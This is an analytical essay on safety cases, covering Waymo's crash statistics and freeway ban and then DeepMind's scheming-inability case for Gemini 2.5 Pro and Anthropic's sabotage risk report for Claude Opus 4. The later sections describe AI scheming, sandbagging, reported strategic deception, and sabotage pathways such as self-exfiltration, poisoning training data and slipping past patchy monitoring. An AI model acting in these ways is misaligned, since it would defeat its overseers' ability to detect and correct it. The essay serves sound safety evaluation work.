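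The car moved again before any executive knew of the crash, so bad leadership that night cannot explain why it moved. A safety case for a driverless taxi needs a claim about what the car does after a collision, and a reviewer could have asked how the software would know that nobody was underneath. Koopman notes that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the woman. But the reviewer would not have needed to foresee the Nissan's part in the crash, because a person can end up under a car in much simpler crashes.

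The reply is only partly right about the decision to keep the cars running. On the afternoon of 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify this, given the fleet's overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for three more weeks. The overall record was evidence that serious crashes were rare, but the engineers were worried about what a car would do in the next one. If Cruise had agreed beforehand which failures would take its cars off the road, Vogt would have had to overrule company policy to keep them running, though he might still have done so.

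## Waymo: what hundreds of millions of miles can and cannot prove

Cruise's executives cited their fleet's overall safety record when they kept its cars running after the October 2023 crash. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a far longer record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving in the same cities. But in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways as an "imminent hazard". The crash figures can be right and the ban still justified, because an average over millions of miles is weak evidence of what a car will do in a situation it rarely meets.

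### The safety case Waymo describes

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the safety case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) calls itself "a methods paper, not a results paper". The top-level claim is that Waymo's driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk, which is also the standard in American vehicle-safety law. The claim covers the whole service, including the staff who advise cars remotely.

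Waymo sorts the dangers into three groups. Some come from the car's design, such as a blind spot between badly placed sensors. Others come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. The rest come from running a taxi service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

Waymo needs a measure and a target for each danger. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a release. For one, Waymo simulates dangerous moments caused by other road users and compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. For another, it compares the new release's predicted crash rate with the human rate. Other criteria cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, cyberattacks, and cars that stop where they block the road. A few measure engineering work instead of driving, such as whether engineers have finished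 analysing the hazards on their list.

A Safety Board makes the final decision on each release. It also sets how many miles the fleet may drive, in which cities, and how quickly the new software spreads through the fleet. A cap on mileage limits the harm from undiscovered faults. Waymo does not think anyone can yet combine all the risks into a single number, so the board has to weigh the twelve results by judgement.

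The twelfth criterion is monitoring. Staff in Waymo's Field Safety programme watch the cars in service for dangers that nobody had identified or accepted beforehand, and Waymo can suspend all or part of the service in response. The staff also check whether the cars perform as the board expected when it approved the release. Approval therefore rests partly on a forecast that later driving can prove wrong.

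Waymo takes some precautions against the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about. The people who write the safety case did not develop the safety methods it examines, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Waymo (2025) also announced that outside auditors from the German testing company TÜV SÜD had read its policies, interviewed its staff and found that its safety-case programme followed industry guidance and an international standard. This is good evidence of a sound process, but a company can follow a sound process and still approve a car that mishandles roadworks. Favarò and colleagues (2025) also omit the numerical targets, so readers cannot use their paper to check whether any release met them.

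### The crash record

Outsiders can check the crash record much more easily. Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison with human drivers, along with the data behind it. The Waymo crashes come from reports that the federal regulator NHTSA requires from every operator of driverless cars. Crashes are included regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was inside the Waymo car. The human crashes come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Because crowded districts have more crashes, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

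| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,020 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 180.

Some obvious objections do not change this reduction much. Police never hear about many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but airbags inflate in empty cars too, and the airbag figures show the same reduction.

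The comparison group matters more. It includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars from recent model years. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk driving.

The average also combines very different results. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. It combines years of software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has not driven enough freeway miles for a comparison.

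Before a release, Waymo claims in its safety case that its cars are safe enough. Afterwards, it uses these crash figures to check whether its process worked, not to prove that claim.

### How many miles would be enough

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without killing anyone. Its true fatality rate may still be well above zero, because dangerous cars can avoid a fatal crash by luck. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small.

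By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given the fleet less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. At the cutoff, e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* is about 3. The fleet's owner can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it.

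Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but the distance alone is not enough. The calculation requires a run with no deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even a run with no deaths would show only that the cars were no deadlier than American traffic as a whole in 2013, including motorcycles and lorries.

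Showing that the cars are better takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars killed 20% fewer people per mile, a developer would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so demonstrating a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles. Bigger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate, and Waymo's is far bigger than 20%. The injury result is therefore statistically solid, while the evidence on deaths alone remains thin.

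Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's record is consistent with that conclusion because the company built up its miles by running driverless cars on public roads. It needed some other reason to believe that the first of those trips would be safe.

### What a clean run predicts

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software-reliability researchers at City University in London, reached an even less encouraging result in 1993. Suppose someone knows nothing about a system's failure rate beforehand and treats every rate as equally likely. After *t* miles without a failure, the chance of driving another *s* miles without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A hundred million clean miles therefore give an even chance of another hundred million, but a one-in-eleven chance of another billion. This assurance doesn't last long for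 a growing fleet, which takes less and less time to repeat all the driving it has ever done.

In practice engineers do know something beforehand, since they designed the car to be safe and tested it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes how its writer and colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to include this knowledge. They found that confidence after a safe run depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify before it.

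A simplified example shows how heavily the conclusion depends on the evidence an engineer had before the test miles were driven. Suppose a car's true rate is either 0.5 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and the fleet drives 100 million miles without a death. The safer car has a 61% chance of doing this and the more dangerous one a 14% chance, so the result multiplies the odds in favour of the safer car by about 4.5. An engineer who had good reason to be 90% sure of the safer rate can now be 98% sure. One who was only 10% sure can now be 33% sure, and should still think the car is probably the more dangerous kind.

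### When the software or the road changes

All of these calculations assume that future miles will be like past ones. When safety engineers discussed Kalra and Paddock's figures on the same mailing list, Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that a comparison with human drivers holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions".

A software update can break this assumption even if the cars stay on the same streets. If only the new release's own miles counted, 20 million miles without a death would rule out only rates above 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Ignoring all earlier miles is too strict, because much of a car's behaviour usually carries over from one release to the next. Waymo uses data from older releases that it considers still relevant, and adds simulations and tests of the new one. But someone has to justify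 the judgement that the old behaviour carried over, which nobody did at the online shop with the refund chatbot when the supplier replaced the model.

A new type of road is a bigger change. A car that has spent years on city streets has had little practice with closed freeway ramps or with highway patrol cars slowing several lanes of traffic at 60 mph. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo separately reviews its operations and incident management when it expands to freeways. By November 2026, it allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

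For rare situations, counting encounters makes more sense than counting miles. By the same 3/*n* rule, Waymo's cars would need to handle about 300 lane closures in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that they mishandle fewer than one in a hundred. A fleet can drive a very long way before it meets 300 lane closures, and every uneventful mile in between improves its per-mile average.

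### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and issued a recall that December, reporting no collisions. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, and said that most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The fix may still have helped, since a larger fleet meets more school buses. To find out, investigators would need to know how many such buses the cars met before and after the fix, and how often they failed to stop.

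The freeway failures followed a similar course. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars later entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps Waymo took after similar incidents on 18 May.

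Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state, although the order covered only California, and kept operating on city streets. This was a more cautious response than Cruise's in 2023, even though Waymo had a much better overall record that it could have cited in its defense. But Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

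Two more recalls followed within days. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo issued one of them because vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported 11 such entries and noted that Waymo's filing contained no final fix. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with these entries.

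The other recall was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Two years earlier, TÜV SÜD had confirmed in closed-course tests that the cars could recognise officers' instructions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). Both findings can be true, because a car may recognise an officer's signal to stop and still set off again too early, particularly at a busy junction unlike a test course.

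### Why the average hardly moves

If all 11 entries into closed lanes had injured someone, and Waymo had added them to its crash comparison, its total would have risen from about 180 injury crashes to about 190. Its headline reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 81%. If all 11 had caused serious injuries or deaths, Waymo would have had 14 such crashes instead of three. Human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance, so Waymo could still have advertised a 76% reduction. A large overall reduction in crashes can therefore hide a serious danger to road crews working in closed lanes.

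The entries injured nobody and happened on freeways, which the comparison leaves out, so they could not have changed the crash figures. Favarò and colleagues had written in 2023 that aggregate measures used alone can miss poor performance in a single scenario. Waymo's method therefore allowed for a claim about closed lanes. Since the company keeps the safety case private, outsiders cannot tell whether it contained such a claim or what evidence supported it.

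By November, Waymo already knew from the May incidents and the June recall that its cars could drive into closed construction zones, though the danger may have surprised the company in the spring. The newer claim, that the corrections had worked, failed in the autumn. Only watching the cars on real roads could show that the problem had persisted, and the same is true of the school buses. If Waymo had revised a safety case after each recall, it would have needed a safety performance indicator for each fix, such as the share of closures that cars entered, and a threshold for taking the cars off the freeway again.

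It is less clear how much of this Waymo discovered through its own monitoring. Potter mentions a viral video of a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo may well have known about every incident first, but the DMV concluded that the cars were a hazard, and that the incidents were serious enough to stop freeway driving, before Waymo withdrew the cars.

There is a strong argument for keeping Waymo's cars on city streets, because without them passengers would go back to cars driven by people, who crash more often there. California left that service alone. Waymo has no comparable crash figures for freeways, so nobody knows whether its passengers were safer there than with a human driver.

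The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem effectively, which will be difficult while its driverless cars cannot use those roads. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the order prohibits "operating or testing its driverless vehicles" on the state's freeways. That wording seems to allow tests with a person at the wheel, and Waymo can also use simulations and staged closures on private tracks. A few hundred of those without a mistake would be a reasonable start, though the software Waymo installed after May presumably passed its tests too.

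## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case under outside review

Waymo can count its crashes, but a model that schemed successfully would leave few signs for an AI laboratory to count. In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it was misaligned, because it lacked the necessary abilities. A developer who can show that a model lacks these abilities does not have to show that its aims are good, which is much harder.

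In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found the safety case unusually clear and open, but thought it fell well short of what such a high-stakes decision would demand.

### Two abilities a schemer would need

DeepMind's argument concerns stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around the people and software that oversee a model. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use facts about itself and the setting it runs in. The argument has two main claims:

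1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names the threats DeepMind had in mind: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions.

DeepMind justified requiring so much stealth by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled to succeed. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited other researchers' work and called it expert consensus.

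If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect. DeepMind could therefore be wrong about Gemini's stealth and still be right overall if Gemini lacked situational awareness.

### How Gemini scored

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer-support worker who must close as many tickets as possible. Breaking the company's rules is quicker, but an overseer may notice. DeepMind compared the model's scores with those of people who did the same tasks. In one awareness test, the task needs a longer answer than a setting allows, so the model has to notice the setting and change it.

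Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives results from 50 attempts at each test. Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its best awareness score was 42%, on a task in which it had to give itself access to more tools. It did better on the stealth tests, succeeding about 44% of the time at sabotaging a person's decision and about 35% of the time on another test, a rate similar to people's. It seldom succeeded on the other three stealth tests.

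These results are better evidence that Gemini lacked situational awareness than that it lacked stealth. DeepMind had set the stealth threshold at the level of top humans, so matching a typical person falls short of it. But DeepMind had tested few people, and it warned that the human scores should be taken "with a pinch of salt". In its own summary, Google said the risk of severe harm was low because the model's situational awareness was limited.

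### Four person-months of review

The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers had no other contact with the company. METR, which evaluates AI models, has had closer contact with Anthropic when reviewing that company's risk reports.

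The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Authors who follow it set out their claims, evidence and reasoning as in any safety case, and then they and their reviewers search for defeaters. The authors must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or assess and openly accept the risk. Until they do, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The goal is a safety case with no remaining credible doubt that could change its conclusion.

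The reviewers first read the safety case separately to avoid adopting one another's opinions. They then worked together to model the system, trace ways it could cause harm and write three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They followed Leveson's advice to offset the developer's confirmation bias by trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

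That approach has its own bias, and some of the complaints are that the safety case departs from Bloomfield's method, which discourages "either/or" arguments like DeepMind's. But most of the main findings do not depend on the method. The reviewers say that many of them were already apparent on a first reading, and that with closer contact they could have asked for the missing information immediately.

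A faster review would have mattered, because this one appeared eleven months after the safety case, when Google had already replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. DeepMind had said that its conclusion should also hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months. A review of the same length, begun on the day the safety case was published, would have finished about a month before that period ended.

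### What the safety case left out

DeepMind did not define "severe harm". In another paper it had described such harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide exactly where to draw the line. Society probably should decide how much harm to tolerate, but nobody can check the claim without a provisional figure. The online shop's safety case would have been useless if it had promised to prevent "serious losses" and left customers to decide what counted as serious. The reviewers had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

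The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case covered Gemini alone or Gemini together with its tools, memory, monitoring software and human supervisors. They divided the full system into eleven components and said that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. This is a little harsh, since according to Google's report, DeepMind ran Gemini in the tests inside software that helped it plan and reflect. But the awareness tests mostly covered a single session, so they could not show what a model might learn about its surroundings if it remembered earlier tasks.

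The deployment setting was just as unclear. DeepMind said the safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Because Google runs Search, Android and Chrome, the scope of deployment affects how much damage a model could do.

The four-month limit was informal, and DeepMind did not say which test result would end the safety case sooner. This matters because some of the abilities behind scheming, such as planning well and understanding its surroundings, also make a model more useful. Google's engineers were therefore working to improve abilities that the safety case needed Gemini to lack.

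The reviewers found no proper hazard analysis. DeepMind described its three threats in prose but did not rate their severity or likelihood, set a target for the risk, or estimate what risk remained. The reviewers made their own list of ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm, and several involved no scheming. For example, an engineer might give a coding assistant too much access, and a colleague might approve a faulty change that brings down cloud services used by hospitals and airlines.

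The top-level claim in DeepMind's paper was that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm at all, which covers accidents even though most of the paper is about scheming. The reviewers understood this broad wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how strong ordinary oversight is.

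The reviewers rightly commended DeepMind for publishing the argument and releasing the tests for others to use, which made these faults easy to find. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field. DeepMind had itself raised about half of the 20 or so defeaters they listed. It acknowledged, for instance, that an AI model can work faster than people can check and that companies have commercial reasons to supervise AI less closely than they supervise staff. It thought its conclusion would hold for the near future anyway, but it did not estimate the risk from these doubts or explain why that risk was acceptable.

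### Two accidents as counter-examples

DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Its diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for that claim. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short passage making the comparison. They offered two accidents as evidence against the claim.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change got through the usual checks, though nobody at either company was hiding anything.

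Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded that threshold. It shows that DeepMind's claim about people is false as written, because CrowdStrike's employees were under ordinary oversight and severe harm still followed.

CrowdStrike's implications for scheming are less clear. DeepMind's underlying idea was that people who *intend* severe harm usually get caught, which an accident does not directly contradict. Software companies make a huge number of changes, and a few faulty ones slip through by chance. A schemer would have to know beforehand which harmful change would get through, which is harder than making a mistake. But the accident shows that checks can miss a very damaging change that nobody tried to disguise. A schemer might therefore need less stealth than DeepMind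 assumed, at least where one change can do all the damage.

The reviewers also mention, but only in passing, the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions of euros in 2008 on a trader's bets. That case is closer to scheming than either accident because the trader deliberately hid what he was doing.

These cases weaken half of the argument, though none shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm. If a schemer doesn't need much stealth, poor stealth scores are no longer reassuring, and DeepMind has to rely on the evidence that Gemini lacked situational awareness.

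### How doubts add up

DeepMind did not say how confident it was in its conclusion. Even an author who is confident in every part of a safety case may have good reason to doubt the whole. Suppose a top-level claim requires ten smaller claims to be true, and the author is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, meaning the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

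Claims in a real safety case are seldom independent, but a reviewer can still calculate the minimum confidence to have in all ten together. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of those chances, or 50%. The reviewer can therefore be at least 50% confident that all ten are true, however the claims are related. Confidence is that low only if no two claims can be false at once. If the claims must be all true or all false, it is 95%.

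In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both calculations on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Steve Barrett, the lead author, later led the DeepMind review. This part of the case had seven components, which together supported the claim that a developer would spot a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. With illustrative confidence levels for the components, some as low as 60%, multiplication gave 20% confidence in the claim, and the guaranteed minimum was zero. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component.

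DeepMind's argument is easier to support because Gemini need only lack one of two abilities, stealth or awareness. Someone who is 80% sure that Gemini lacks the necessary stealth, and 80% sure that it lacks the necessary awareness, can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one, if the two judgements are independent. The judgements probably aren't independent, since one flaw could spoil both sets of tests. The person must also believe that a schemer needs both abilities. If they are only 60% sure of that, the argument as DeepMind wrote it gives them about 58% confidence in the conclusion. Better tests would hardly raise this figure, because most of the doubt is about whether a schemer needs both abilities.

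This doesn't mean a 42% chance of disaster, because the conclusion could be true for some other reason, and a model able to cause severe harm may not be inclined to.

The arithmetic has other limits. A danger that nobody thought of does not enter the calculation. The Nimrod's safety case left out the overflow valve, for example, and multiplying confidence figures would not have revealed the omission. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that the method also penalises thoroughness, because splitting one vague claim into five precise ones improves the argument but usually lowers its score. The starting figures are judgements too. The researchers had language models play a panel of experts to make such judgements repeatable, but a repeatable judgement can still be wrong. They found that estimating confidence was most useful for showing authors which doubts to work on, and they cite Bloomfield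 and Rushby's advice to use the resulting numbers mainly for less critical systems.

### What a failed test shows

A model that fails a test may be incapable of the task, or it may have needed clearer instructions, better tools or more attempts, as DeepMind acknowledged. Test scores therefore set a minimum for a model's ability, not a maximum.

The small number of attempts is one reason for caution. By the 3/*n* rule that applies to Waymo's miles, 50 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 6%. A model that succeeds once in every hundred attempts would have a 60% chance of failing all 50. Whether such a low rate is dangerous depends on whether overseers notice the failed attempts. If they do, they will almost certainly stop the model long before it succeeds, but if the failures look like ordinary mistakes, the model can keep trying.

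Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model from 2026, for misalignment and for the ability to automate AI research. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Google reported gains on both kinds of test but considered the model too inconsistent to reach its thresholds.

The tests were also narrow in range. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness tests required much the same thing, noticing and changing a setting that blocked a task. They counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. They thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim and two others gave weak evidence against it.

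The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. A model without situational awareness would fail the awareness tests, but so would a model that had awareness and was bad at planning or using tools. They concluded that the scores moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the awareness or stealth that would matter in real use.

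DeepMind listed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, as a possible flaw but took no steps to rule it out. Arguing that Gemini knew too little about its situation to fail on purpose would have been circular, because the tests were supposed to establish how much Gemini knew.

Evidence beyond the test results could help show whether a model failed because it was unable to pass or because it chose to fail. Gemini writes out its reasoning before it acts, so a deliberate failure might show up there. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to reason through its situation and find a workable strategy, which looks more like inability than pretence. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google found 99.98% of the reasoning transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output, but warned that later models' reasoning might be less legible.

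Research in 2026 made test scores harder to interpret. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, although people often assume that models behave better. The model took undesirable actions after reasoning that a scenario was artificial, often because it treated the scenario as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means or as a simulation without consequences. A reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* cites a similar finding, that awareness of being tested made models act more safely in some cases and less safely in others.

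Those studies examined how Gemini tends to behave, while DeepMind's safety case depends on what Gemini can do. In a test of ability, it helps if a model treats the scenario as a puzzle, because it will then try to solve it. But a model that recognises the test and holds back will appear less capable than it is. Since recognising a test can make a model try harder or hold back, testers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the score.

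The reviewers doubt that testing alone could ever be enough. They say engineers who build systems capable of severe harm usually have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take three billion trials without a failure. Those engineers also use evidence about a system's design and development, and DeepMind offered little of either.

### Whether the safety case decided anything

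The reviewers judged the safety case as if a deployment depended on it, but they could not tell whether any deployment did. It may have been exploratory research, and a research paper can reasonably leave out a hazard log. Google had cited the safety case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, which is Google's equivalent of a system card.

The dates do not settle the question. The public was already using the model in April, a month before DeepMind published the safety case (Fortune, *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release, so DeepMind may have had the results by then. But that September, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its misalignment thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

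Google nevertheless used the argument two months later. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Outside testers had found that it showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google accepted that this could affect users, but said severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That may well have been correct, but Google relied on an argument it still described as exploratory to dismiss the most serious reading of the testers' warning.

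The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, includes a threshold for these abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Google now treats a model as an acceptable risk if it reaches none of the framework's thresholds. If a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness threshold, Google will periodically assess the risk of misalignment and add safeguards if necessary. It requires a safety case only at higher "critical" thresholds, which for misalignment measure how far a model can speed up or automate AI research. A model with the stealth and situational awareness that DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked would therefore not need a safety case for those abilities alone.

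## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports: assessing models already in use

DeepMind relied on one main argument, that Gemini lacked the abilities a schemer would need. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned to defend Claude Opus 4 with three separate arguments but found none strong enough. On 28 October 2025 it instead published a report that combined dozens of smaller claims. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible".

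Anthropic uses "sabotage" for harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This excludes deliberate misuse by people and lesser faults such as flattering users. Most of the report covers Opus 4's use inside Anthropic, where models tend to get powerful access first.

### Cannot, would not, would be caught

Samuel Bowman, the report's first author, described the original plan in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). His team would argue that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that staff would notice and stop it if it tried. As with DeepMind's two abilities, any one of these claims would have been enough to make the case.

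The first argument failed for simple forms of sabotage because, Bowman said, models that nobody is watching can "do a lot of quite scary things". The second almost worked, because Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign plans, but he could not rule out that something odd in one conversation would make a model act out of character and give it a chance to do damage. The third argument needed monitoring that no leading laboratory had fully built, partly because of difficult trade-offs over privacy and response time.

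The team therefore started from the harm and described nine pathways to catastrophe, each beginning with something the model would have to do. For each pathway, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be, then rated the reasons for thinking this unlikely. The last two columns of the table give its ratings for two of those reasons.

| What the model would do | How often | How complex | Reassurance from its apparent lack of bad goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
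|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage a few important safety experiments | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hide weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupt the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Leak secrets to harm Anthropic | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
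| Copy itself out of Anthropic and run on its own | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
| Keep unauthorised copies running inside Anthropic | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage research at other AI companies | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distort decisions in a major government | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

Three general claims about Opus 4 supported the ratings: it was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. To test the second claim, Anthropic had models do an ordinary task while secretly doing a harmful one. Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time when it could plan in private. When a monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4 kept mentioning the secret task.

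If a pathway requires many harmful actions, even poor monitoring has many chances to catch one. Anthropic's monitoring was patchy. For more than 90% of employees, an automated supervisor checked 10% of the changes and commands that Claude's coding tool wrote. A similar supervisor caught half of the invented attacks in one test.

Suppose monitoring catches only 5% of harmful actions. A model that needs to take only one will probably go undetected. But if it needs to take 50, and each has the same independent chance of being caught, monitoring will catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. That figure is too high if the model has learnt what the monitoring misses, because it can then repeat an action that goes undetected.

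Leaking a secret takes one simple action, so neither the model's clumsiness nor repeated monitoring does much to prevent it. Anthropic considered leaks the least well-controlled pathway and the most likely to cause a significant incident, but also the one that leads least directly to catastrophe.

### Why Anthropic called it a risk report

Bowman avoided the term "safety case" because in other industries it often implies rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) also avoided it in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because it might suggest that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance, when they were only describing the risk they found.

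The second reason matters more. Anyone could check whether the online shop had kept to its limit of $1,000 a month. But Anthropic's team could not agree on a probability and gave no number for "very low", so readers cannot tell where it ends and "low" begins. No decision depended on the report, either. Opus 4 fell below the threshold at which Anthropic's policy requires such a report, and the company wrote this one for practice.

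Anthropic was more precise than DeepMind about when its assessment would stop being valid. It listed 13 assumptions, each with an example of what would undermine it. One example was a new model trained with at least five times as much reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Another was using a model in a risky way when fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing.

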